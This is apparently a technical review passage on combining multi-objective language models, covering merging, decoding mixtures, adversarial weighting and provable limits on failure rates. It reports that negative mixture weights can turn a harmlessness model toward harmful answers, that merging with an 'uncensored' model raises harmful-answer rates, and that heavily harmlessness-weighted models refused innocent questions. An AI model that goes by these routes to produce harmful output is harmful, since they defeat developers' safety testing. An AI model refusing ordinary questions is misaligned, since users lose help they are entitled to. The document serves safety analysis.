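Bone Soups, a method Xie and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains each component model on a mixture of the rewards, such as (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), instead of on a single reward. The merging coefficients then have to account for these mixtures. If averaging parameters also averages the weightings behind them, a user who wants (0.6, 0.4) needs coefficients of 0.75 and 0.25, since 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. For (1, 0) the coefficients are 1.75 and −0.75, which puts the merged model outside the range between its components.

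Lee and colleagues compared the two methods on LLaMA-2-7B, using 11 weightings of humour and helpfulness on prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset with many harmful requests. The lowest reward across the weightings was 0.67 for Bone Soups and 0.35 for rewarded soups, and the averages were 1.23 and 1.00. Bone Soups also did better when the objectives were harmlessness and helpfulness, and on a summary task. They left out a further extrapolation step from Bone Soups because the released code tuned it on data that overlapped with the training set.

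The results depend heavily on the mixtures used in training. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the range of trade-offs collapsed with the mixtures that Xie and colleagues recommend, (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), possibly because components trained on such similar mixtures require extreme coefficients. Reaching (1, 0) would take coefficients of 3 and −2, and Shi and colleagues found that averaging broke down at −2.

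### Distilling specialists into one model

Large developers also combine specialists by distillation from several teachers, which trains one student model to imitate them all, as with Beam and MiMo-V2-Flash. This method doesn't require the specialists' parameters to be close together, but it fixes the balance between the specialists during training, so a new weighting requires another round of distillation.

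In principle, the student can have a guarantee relative to its teacher. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the KL divergence from student to teacher over whole responses is D, then by Pinsker's inequality their average scores differ by at most √(D/2). D is the expected sum of the per-token divergences in text the student writes. A divergence of 0.001 per token over 200 tokens gives D = 0.2, so the student's average score could be up to 0.32 below the teacher's.

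That bound is loose even though the imitation is very close, and it holds only for the kinds of prompt on which the divergence was measured. When a request combines two specialities, such as a coding task with a safety problem, there is no single teacher to compare against. Beam's refusal rates, for instance, come from tests rather than from such a bound.

### Putting the weighting into the model

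Lee and colleagues describe several kinds of conditioned model, which differ in where the weighting enters:

- Panacea writes the weights into the network itself, as scaling factors in every layer that it fine-tunes.
- Conditional Language Policy keeps several copies of some parameters and combines them according to the weights.
- MO-ODPO states the weights in the prompt. The model writes pairs of responses during training and learns to prefer the one with the higher weighted reward.
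- Rewards-in-Context puts target scores in the prompt instead of weights, and trains the model on examples labelled with the scores they earned.

In all four, behaviour at a weighting that was rare or absent in training depends on how the network generalises. Universal successor features have the same weakness, but with them GPI can compare the network's prediction with stored alternatives before acting. A conditioned language model makes no such comparison and writes the response that training has associated with "60% helpful", even if another setting would get a higher reward under those weights.

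A developer can recover a gap bound by using the nearest weighting on a grid instead of interpolating. Suppose the model is within η of the best possible score at each grid weighting, and each of two goals is scored from 0 to 1. With a grid in steps of 0.1, each weight is at most 0.05 from its value at the nearest grid point, so moving to that point changes any response's total by at most 0.05. By the argument behind the gap bound for finished responses, the nearest grid setting is therefore within 0.1 + η of the best possible score. Entering the exact weighting may well work better, but there is no proof that it does. Establishing η is the difficult part, because it requires knowing the best possible score.

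Sometimes users don't know what weighting they want. *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to predict one from the prompt. To produce the training targets, reward models score responses that people preferred, and a softmax turns each response's scores into weights. For example, a response that scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. But the weights depend on the reward models' arbitrary zero points, so adding 1 to every harmlessness score would make these two weights equal.

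*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the weight predictor and the language model together, so that each adapts to the other. It converts the weights into a vector and adds it to the model's last internal state, just before the linear layer that produces the logits. For given weights, this changes each token's logit by the same amount at every position and for every prompt. A higher harmlessness weight can make "sorry" more likely relative to "sure", but it can't directly make that change larger for dangerous requests than for ordinary ones.

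Both methods also focus training on the weightings that the predictor identifies as suitable for each prompt. This avoids training on unlikely combinations, but a user who wants an unusual weighting may get one that the model was trained on less.

### Weightings that training neglects

Sampling weightings at random doesn't solve this problem. Researchers usually draw them from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter per goal. With two goals, parameters of (1, 1) make all weightings equally likely, (5, 5) favours weightings that treat the goals about equally, and (0.5, 0.5) favours weightings that put most of the weight on one goal.

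Lee and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with each of these settings. For harmlessness and helpfulness, (5, 5) gave the best results of the three. For humour and helpfulness, it gave the worst, with almost no range of trade-offs, and (0.5, 0.5) recovered much of the range. They report a similar problem in earlier work, where the best setting for MO-ODPO was 1.0 on one benchmark and 0.7 on another, and changing it had opposite effects on the two.

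An increase in the average return can hide losses at some weightings. Suppose 10% of the sampled weightings are hard, and a change in the model lowers the return by 1 at those and raises it by 1 at the rest. The average return rises by 0.8, so training to maximize the average favors the change, even though it leaves users with hard weightings worse off.

### Choosing the weightings adversarially

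Lee and colleagues' own method, MAESTRO, changes the distribution during training. The weighting appears in the prompt, for example as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each goal. Training then aims for

max over the model, min over α, of the average return when w ~ Dirichlet(α)

The inner minimum acts as an adversary by selecting the distribution of weightings on which the current model earns the least reward. Each round of training has three steps.

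1. Draw 8 prompts and a weighting for each from the current distribution. The model responds, and every response is ranked within the batch on each goal, so that a goal with larger raw scores doesn't dominate.
2. Update the distribution. If responses with more weight on goal i earned less than average, α_i rises, and goal i will tend to get more weight in the next draw. The update multiplies α_i by a positive factor, so it always stays positive.
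3. Draw 64 new prompts with weightings from the updated distribution and train the model on them with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the real weighted rewards.

The adversary chooses a Dirichlet distribution over weightings because the single worst weighting can jump as the model improves. Lee and colleagues cap each of the distribution's α parameters at 100, which keeps some spread. With two goals, the cap means that the lowest average return the adversary can reach is at most 0.14L above the return at the single worst weighting, where L measures how fast the return changes as the weighting moves. However, a Dirichlet distribution over two goals can only have one peak in the middle or concentrate at the ends, so it can't focus on two separate low-return weightings in between.

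A weighting can also have a low return even when the model is already doing as well as possible there. Suppose the goals conflict at equal weights, so the best possible return is 0.8 there and 2 at a corner of the simplex. If the model earns 0.8 at equal weights and 1.5 at the corner, only the corner of the two has room for improvement, but the formal objective directs the adversary to equal weights. Training that always chose the weighting with the lowest return, a competitor to Alegre and colleagues' training order, stalled for this reason. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, returns were far higher at the corners than near the centre. Targeting the weighting where the model falls furthest below the best possible return would require an estimate of that best return at each weighting.

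### What the optimality result assumes

V*(w) is the highest return that the network could reach if it trained for the weighting w alone. Lee and colleagues assume that a single setting of the parameters achieves a return within ε of V*(w) for every w. They prove that this setting is also within ε of the best possible value of the adversarial objective, whatever set of distributions the adversary can choose from.

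The result follows because, at each weighting w, no model achieves a value above V*(w), which is at most ε above the assumed model's value. Averaging over any distribution of weightings preserves this inequality, and so does taking the minimum over distributions.

The result assumes a gap of at most ε at every weighting and concludes that the model does well on the training objective. A gap bound would need the converse, which is false, as Lee and colleagues point out. If the best possible returns at two weightings are 0.5 and 2, a model that earns 0.5 at both has the best possible worst-case return but is still 1.5 short at the second.

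The theorem doesn't show that training finds the assumed model, either. Because of the ranking in step 1, the adversary's updates don't follow the exact gradient of the objective, and Lee and colleagues call them a heuristic. Comparing the model with separately trained ones can give a lower bound on ε, but not an upper bound for weightings nobody checked. The KL penalty also adds to ε, because V*(w) leaves it out.

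### Results and cost

The table shows results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, averaged over five training runs. Coverage is the area of score combinations that at least one of the 11 tested weightings matches or beats, so higher is better.

| Method | GPU hours | Coverage | Average return | Return at the worst weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 18.53 | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
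| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 |

MAESTRO did best on every measure and used less than half the computation of any other method. With humour and helpfulness as the objectives, its return at the worst weighting was 1.08, compared with 0.67 for Bone Soups, the next best method. It also matched or beat models that Lee and colleagues trained separately for each weighting. This suggests that ε is small at the tested points, though the separate models may have been well short of optimal.

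The adversary accounts for only part of the advantage. Compared with training the same model on fixed distributions, it made a modest difference for harmlessness and helpfulness and a much larger one for humour and helpfulness. The tests also provide little evidence about weightings far from any in training, because a Dirichlet distribution covers the whole simplex and the model may have been trained on weightings close to all 11 points.

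On summaries, with quality and faithfulness as the goals, MAESTRO had the highest coverage by a small margin but only the third-highest average return, and Bone Soups did better than MAESTRO at the worst weighting. The two goals hardly conflict, since their reward models ranked two responses the same way 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, compared with 26% for harmlessness and helpfulness. With a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO gave nearly the same response at every weighting.

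Lee and colleagues also rescored the harmlessness and helpfulness responses with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context fell far behind, probably because it had learned to satisfy the particular reward models it was trained with. Rescoring also exposed a fault in all the methods on another dataset, HH-RLHF. When most of the weight was on harmlessness, the models refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original reward model gave these refusals high scores, but the new one gave them low scores.

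## When a combined language model leaves its components' tested envelope

Developers usually express safety as a rate. For example, one component might give an unwanted answer 1% of the time on a fixed set of prompts, and another 4%. Under most of the rules developers use to combine components, these rates don't limit the combined model's rate.

### Choosing a model for each response or for each token

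The simplest rule, which picks one component at random to write each whole response, does limit the failure rate. If component i is picked with probability λ_i and has failure rate r_i, the combined rate is λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + …, which can't exceed the highest r_i. For example, two components with rates of 1% and 4% and equal probabilities have a combined rate of 2.5%. In a conversation, the same component has to write every turn, because the tests may not have covered replies to another model's earlier text. The rule never produces a compromise, so a user who wants a balance between helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes gets a fully helpful answer and sometimes a fully harmless one.

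Averaging the components' probabilities at every token looks similar but gives no limit. Suppose model 1 always writes "drug A, 5 mg" and model 2 always writes "drug B, 500 mg", and both doses are correct. Suppose also that model 2 would continue any drug name with "500 mg", which tests never reveal because model 2 never writes "drug A". An equal blend writes "drug A" half the time, and half of those times it continues with "500 mg". A quarter of its responses therefore recommend 100 times the correct dose of drug A, an error that neither component makes.

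The error comes from keeping the weights fixed, which in effect makes the blend pick a new model for every token. To match the results of picking one model at random for each response, the blend would have to multiply each component's weight by the probability that the component gave to the text so far. After "drug A", model 2's weight would then be zero and the dose would always be 5 mg. Switching by action value, as GPI does, also puts no limit on how far the combination can depart from its components. In the three-option example, GPI always took a harmful option that both components avoided.

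### A limit for multiplied probabilities

If multi-objective decoding takes its weighted geometric mean over whole responses, the component rates do limit the result. The combined policy is

q(y) = Π_i π_i(y)^(w_i) / Z, where Z = Σ_y Π_i π_i(y)^(w_i)

Let U be the set of unwanted responses, so that r_i is the total probability that component i gives to U. For non-negative weights that sum to one, Hölder's inequality then gives

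q(U) = (1/Z) Σ_{y in U} Π_i π_i(y)^(w_i) ≤ (1/Z) Π_i r_i^(w_i)

The combined rate is therefore at most the weighted geometric mean of the component rates, divided by Z. Z measures how much the components overlap, and is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they favour different responses.

The geometric mean helps the developer. If one component never produces the unwanted output, neither does the mixture. If the components produce it at rates of 0.01% and 4%, the geometric mean at equal weights is 0.2%, about a tenth of the ordinary average. But dividing by Z can more than cancel this advantage. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the third is unwanted. Component 1 gives them probabilities of 0.899, 0.001 and 0.1, and component 2 gives them 0.001, 0.899 and 0.1.

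| Weight on component 1 | Overlap Z | Rate of the unwanted response |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 0.22 | 45% |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 62.5% |

Each component strongly favours a response that the other almost never gives, so the mixture suppresses both, and the unwanted response becomes the most likely. The bound is exact here, at 0.1/0.16 = 62.5%.

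A developer can estimate Z before deploying the mixture. For two components at equal weights, Z is the average of √(π₂(y)/π₁(y)) over responses sampled from component 1. The standard error of an estimate from n samples is at most 1/√n. Ten thousand samples can show that Z is about 0.16, but they may not distinguish a Z of 0.001 from zero. Z also depends on the prompt, so an average over prompts can hide low overlap on a few of them.

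In practice, developers rescale the probabilities at every token, so the overlaps multiply. If the overlap at each position is at least z, the bound for a response of T tokens is the geometric mean divided by z^T. Even if two models are very similar, with an overlap of 0.99 at every token, the bound for a 1,000-token response allows a rate 1/0.99^1000, or about 23,000, times the geometric mean.

Such an increase is possible. Suppose both components have memorised a private text of 1,000 tokens and give each correct next token a probability of 98%. They split the remaining 2% differently between two alternatives, so their overlap is 0.99. Each component then reproduces the whole text 1.7 times in a billion attempts, and the mixture reproduces it 39,000 times in a billion.

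Parameter averaging has no corresponding formula because, as the sign-reversal example showed, the components' behaviour doesn't determine how their average behaves.

### Negative weights

Hölder's inequality doesn't apply to negative weights, and with them a safer component can make the mixture more dangerous. With weights of (2, −1), the mixture is proportional to π₁²/π₂. Suppose there are two possible responses, one harmful and one harmless, and component 1 gives the harmful response 1% of the time while component 2 gives it 0.01% of the time. The harmful response then scores 0.01²/0.0001 = 1 and the harmless one scores about 0.98, so the mixture is harmful about half the time. If component 2's harmful rate falls to 0.001%, the mixture's rate rises to 91%.

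Shi and colleagues measured the effect of such weights with one model trained for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The helpful model alone averaged −8.26 on harmlessness. The mixture scored −11.96 at weights of (2, −1) and −14.88 at (5, −4). Helpfulness rose from 7.28 to a peak of 8.68 at (4, −3), then fell to 7.49. Shi and colleagues present this as a sign of how steerable the method is. I agree, but the same control lets anyone who can set the weights use a harmlessness model to produce harmful answers.

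### Mixtures outside the components' range

Shi and colleagues also mixed three general-purpose models, one trained for coding, one for safety and one for response quality. The last column of the table gives the percentage of toxic responses, so lower is better there.

| Model | Coding | Reasoning | Mathematics | Toxic responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 41.68 | 49.1 | 33 | 5 |
| Safety model | 26.2 | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0 |
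| Quality model | 27.4 | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 |
| Equal mixture | 21.95 | 55.74 | 48.5 | 0.01 |
| Mixture weighted (0.75, 0.1, 0.15) | 45.12 | 52.96 | 44 | 0.58 |

The equal mixture scores below all three components on coding and above all three on reasoning, so it falls outside their tested range in both directions. However, the coding benchmark has only 164 problems, and the mixture solved about seven fewer than the weakest component, which could be chance. Its shortfall against picking a model at random, which would score about 32, is less likely to be chance. Giving most of the weight to the coding model raised the coding score above every component's. Mixing also kept toxicity low. At the last weighting, 0.58% of the mixture's responses were toxic, compared with almost 4% if a model were picked at random.

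### Safety tests of merged models

Most published safety tests of combined models cover those made by merging parameters. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that merged models may behave unsafely in ways their components do not, and that nobody can test every input. The test results are more mixed than this warning suggests.

The most systematic tests are in *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026), for which Ma, Shi and colleagues built 120 merged models and gave each one 400 harmful requests as plain prompts. They counted an answer as harmful only if two automatic judges agreed that it was. Each merge starts from a base model with safety training and adds a fraction of the difference between a specialist's parameters and the base model's. At a fraction of 1, simple addition gives the specialist itself. One type of specialist was trained for mathematics,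 and the other was a published "uncensored" model with its refusals removed. The table shows the percentage of requests that received a harmful answer.

| Base model and specialist | Base | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 19.5 | 17.5 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, uncensored | 19.5 | 26.8 | 32.5 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 17.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
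| Llama-3.1-8B, uncensored | 17.0 | 18.2 | 24.7 | 30.7 | 38.0 | 53.0 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 48.3 | 51.5 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Mistral-7B, uncensored | 48.3 | 50.7 | 57.8 | 59.0 | 62.7 | 65.2 |

No intermediate model was clearly worse than both of its endpoints. The most that any in these rows exceeded its worse endpoint was 0.3 percentage points, which is within the sampling error of about 2 points. So for this harm and these pairs, testing the two endpoints would have given a reasonable upper limit, but not the rate at a particular setting, because the rate doesn't change evenly between them. For the uncensored Llama merge, it rose by 1 point over the first step and by 15 points over the last.

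Adding a specialist in an ordinary skill can also make a combined model less safe. The mathematics specialist raised Mistral's harmful-answer rate from 48% to 65%, as much as the uncensored model did. Ma and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's weaker safety training, and caution that the apparent improvement on Qwen and Llama came mostly from how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text.

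*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes a similar sweep, from 0.1 to 0.9, between instruction-tuned models and their base models. Safety scores for toxicity fell to about the base model's level, while scores for hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper concludes that any such merge is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone". The measurements are consistent with that, but nobody has proved that a model with averaged parameters is no worse than its worst component. That guarantee does hold when whole responses are chosen at random from the components.

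Merging two models with equal coefficients doesn't guarantee that they influence the merged model equally. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small model, Gemma-3-1B, to rate the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale and another to refuse harmful requests. They merged the two with equal coefficients, using four standard methods.

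| Model | Correct harm ratings | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to rate | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Four merged models | 0.6–12.9% | 81.1–85.3% | 72.9–81.0% |

The merged models kept nearly all the refusals but lost nearly all the ability to judge how harmful a prompt was, so a developer who tested only refusals would have missed the loss. Choosing between the two components at random would have given about 39% correct ratings. Refusal training changed the parameters four to five times as much in every layer, partly because the refusal model had 29 times as much training data. Choudhary and colleagues argue that these larger changes dominated the merge. When they retrained the refusal model on an equal amount of data, three of the four merging methods still reached at most 10.5% accuracy. The fourth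 reached 20% but refused only 29% of harmful requests, about the same as the original model.

The same problem affects adapters, small sets of added parameters that developers train separately and then combine. Zhang, You and colleagues (2025), in *LoRI*, designed adapters whose changes are nearly at right angles to one another, so that they interfere less. A single safety adapter on Llama-3-8B refused 92.8% of harmful requests. After they merged it with adapters for language understanding, mathematics and coding, the model refused 86.6%, so non-refusals almost doubled. Merging ordinary adapters reduced refusals by more. Where safety matters most, they recommend training the safety adapter first and then continuing to train it on each task instead of merging.

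Testing components before combining them helps. In *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), a simple merge of four adapters that had passed an audit reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems from 70.7% to 60.3%, a loss of 10.4 percentage points. When the set included a defective adapter, the loss was 21.7 points. The audit prevented about half the loss, and the rest came from combining adapters that were sound on their own. More careful merging methods brought accuracy back to about the original level.

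Merging can also make a fine-tuned model safer than the original. *SafeMERGE* (2025) replaces only selected layers of a fine-tuned model with a safer blend. For Llama-3.1 fine-tuned on mathematics, the merged model was less harmful than the original and more accurate than the fine-tuned one.

None of these tests found a harmful-answer rate clearly above that of every component. But most of them pair a safe model with a less safe one, so rates in between are unsurprising. The three-response example needs two components that differ in their good answers but share a bad one, and the tests did not look for such cases. An average over 400 requests can also hide a large increase on a few of them.

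### Near access-freeness

Some rules have a behaviour limit by design. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, developed one to stop models from copying protected works. For every such work C, they compare the model p with a safe model that never saw C in training. They call p "k-near access-free" if, for every response y to a prompt x,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x)

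Adding this up over all responses that resemble C shows that p copies C at most 2^k times as often as a model that could copy it only by accident.

To build such a model, they split the training data so that each work appears in only one half, and train models q₁ and q₂ on the two halves. The combined model is

p(y | x) = min( q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x) ) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities sum to one. Since the minimum is never larger than either probability, the rate of any unwanted output is at most the lower of the two component rates divided by Z. Suppose each model recites a different memorised work half the time and otherwise writes the same ordinary text. Their minimum contains only the ordinary text, so the combined model never recites either work, although both components do so constantly. Vyas and colleagues also analyse the equally weighted geometric mean, which is multi-objective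 decoding for whole responses, and prove a similar limit under an extra assumption.

The protection covers only outputs that at least one component avoids. In the three-response example, both components give the unwanted response 10% of the time, and the minimum rule raises that rate to 98%.

The bound here also weakens as the text gets longer. Vyas and colleagues trained two language models with 350 million parameters on separate halves of a web dataset and applied the minimum rule at each token. The combined model predicted text slightly better than its components, and k averaged 0.228 bits per token. Over 1,000 tokens that would be 228 bits, a factor of about 10^68. This factor can still be acceptable for copying, because at about 3.2 bits per token the chance of writing one particular passage of that length by accident is around 2^−3,200. But if a component gives bad medical advice once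 in 1,000 responses, multiplying that rate by 10^68 gives a number far above 1, so the bound does not limit how often the combined model gives such advice.

The minimum rule also ignores the value weighting. A second algorithm by Vyas and colleagues suits recombined policies better because it accepts any model p whose response probabilities the developer can compute. It draws a response from p, keeps it only if p(y | x) is at most 2^k times its probability under each safe model, and otherwise draws again. If a draw passes with probability ν, the algorithm produces any given type of response at most 2^k/ν times as often as the safe model does. A developer could use a mixture at an unseen weighting as p and a well-tested component as the safe model. With k = 1 and half the draws passing, a failure rate of 0.1% in the component would limit the filtered mixture's failure rate to 0.4%.

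For long responses, few draws pass at such a low k. If p's KL divergence from the safe component is 0.05 per token, the typical log-ratio over 200 tokens is about 10, and a threshold that half the draws pass allows a response to be up to roughly 44,000 times as likely as under the safe component. In a test with small images, Vyas and colleagues set k to 500 and kept 96.5% of the draws. None of 2,000 accepted images copied either of the two protected images. The filter worked much better than a factor of 2^500 suggests because copied images had far larger ratios than ordinary ones.

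The developer has to train the extra models, run them all for every response, and know which training data contains the protected work. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy the definition and still enable verbatim copying. The limit applies to a single prompt and gives no protection over many prompts or for a prompt that draws on the ideas in the work.

### Consensus sampling

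The minimum rule fails in the three-response example because it must always give a response. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) lets the combined model decline to answer. The developer has several models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which.

1. Pick a model at random and draw a response y from it.
2. Compute the probability of y under every model. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all of them.
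3. If the response fails, try again, up to R times in total. After R failures, give no answer.

The rate of any unwanted output is then at most R times the average rate of the s safest models. This is because, in each round, the chance of returning a particular y is the average of its s lowest probabilities, which can't exceed its average probability under the s safest models. Adding up over R rounds gives the factor R. The limit holds for any set of outputs, so the developer doesn't have to define which ones are unwanted. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other rule can abstain less often without allowing more risk in the worst case.

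In the three-response example with s = 1 and R = 1, the combination gives the unwanted response 10% of the time, the same as each component, and gives no answer 90% of the time. The minimum rule instead redistributes that 90%, which raises the probability of the unwanted response to 98%.

The probability of no answer after R rounds is (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the sum over all responses of the average of the s lowest probabilities. For three models of which two are safe and overlap by 0.2, this is at most 0.9^R. To bring abstentions below 1%, the developer needs R = 44, and the guarantee then allows 44 times the safe models' average rate. The trade-off is much worse for long texts. If two models have a geometric overlap of 0.99 at each of 1,000 tokens, Z with s = 1 is at most 1/23,000. The algorithm would then need at least 23,000 rounds to answer 63% of the time, which would weaken the guarantee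 by the same factor. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and consider the method a better fit for short, constrained answers such as yes-or-no decisions.

One test of consensus sampling used an image generator with three sources, one of which secretly encoded a made-up credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would have returned such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 trials at any setting, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with R = 1 to 23%, 10% and then 0% with R = 4. This was an easy case, because the two ordinary sources came from the same model and the third gave zero probability to everything except its own pictures.

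Like the minimum rule, consensus sampling has no parameter for a value weighting. It also assumes that the models counted as safe are safe on the given prompt, and the risk accumulates over repeated use.

### Training with explicit thresholds

A developer can also put the limit into training. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) presents MOPO, which maximises one objective while keeping the others above thresholds. Its updates have a closed form, and it works for models with billions of parameters.

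A threshold on an average score only indirectly limits the rate of unacceptable responses. If harmlessness scores lie between 0 and 1 and average at least 0.99, up to 2% of responses can still score below 0.5. To limit the rate directly, the developer can score each response as 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if not, so that a threshold of 0.99 means at most 1% of responses are unacceptable. Both limits depend on the scores being right, training having reached the threshold, and users' prompts resembling the training prompts.

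Each new set of thresholds requires another training run, which recombination is supposed to avoid. Mixing two policies that each meet a threshold can also produce a policy that exceeds it. If each policy has a rate of 1% and their overlap is 0.16, the geometric mixture's rate can be as high as 6.25%. Choosing one of the policies at random for each response would keep the rate within the threshold.

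### Clean trials at one weighting and at the next

For the other rules, the developer has to test the combined model itself. If its true violation rate is r, the chance that n independent trials are all clean is (1 − r)^n. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so 300 clean trials support a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, and 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%. Thirty clean trials, as in the image test, support only a rate below about 10%.

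These figures apply to one weighting. For policies that exactly maximise weighted reward minus a KL penalty, we can calculate what they imply for another. When the weights change from w to w′, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(φ(y) · (w′ − w)/β) and then rescales. Let D be the difference between the highest and lowest values of φ(y) · (w′ − w) over all responses. After rescaling, no probability can have grown by a factor of more than exp(D/β), so

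rate at w′ ≤ exp(D/β) · rate at w

Suppose there are two goals, each scored from 0 to 1, and 3,000 clean trials at equal weights. The table shows the highest rate at other weightings that is consistent with those trials.

| New weighting | D | Limit with β = 1 | Limit with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.12% | 0.74% |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.4 | 0.15% | 5.5% |
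| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.18% | 40% |

One set of tests covers a wide range of weightings when the penalty is strong, but its results hardly apply even at the next grid point when the penalty is weak. When β = 0.1, supporting a rate of 0.1% at (0.6, 0.4) would take about 22,000 trials at equal weights, compared with 3,000 at (0.6, 0.4) itself.

For token-by-token mixing, the same argument applies only to each token separately, and the factors multiply over the response. If the log-ratio between two components varied by no more than 1 across the possible next tokens, moving 0.1 of the weight could still change a 200-token response's probability by a factor of e^20, or nearly 500 million. Averaged and conditioned networks have no such formula. The Llama merge's 15-point rise over a single step shows how quickly rates can change in practice.

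The number of trials needed to test a full grid grows quickly. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1% at all 66 weightings of a three-goal grid, the developer needs about 7,200 trials without a failure at each weighting, or 475,000 in total. Drawing a random weighting for each trial, in the proportions that users choose them, takes only 3,000 trials without a failure, but it limits only the average failure rate over users. A weighting that 1% of users choose could still have a failure rate of 10%.

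It therefore helps to choose the test weightings carefully. For GPI, the corner weights are good candidates because an option that no component takes is most likely to win there, as in the three-option example. For geometric mixtures, the overlap Z equals 1 when one component has all the weight and is at most 1 otherwise, so the developer can estimate Z across weightings and prompts and test where it is lowest. For merged parameters, the developer can run a coarse sweep to find where the rate changes fastest, then test more weightings in that part of the range.

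The developer can also answer every request with the model for the nearest tested weighting, the same step used to bound the gap for conditioned models. The measured rate then applies to the model that answers.
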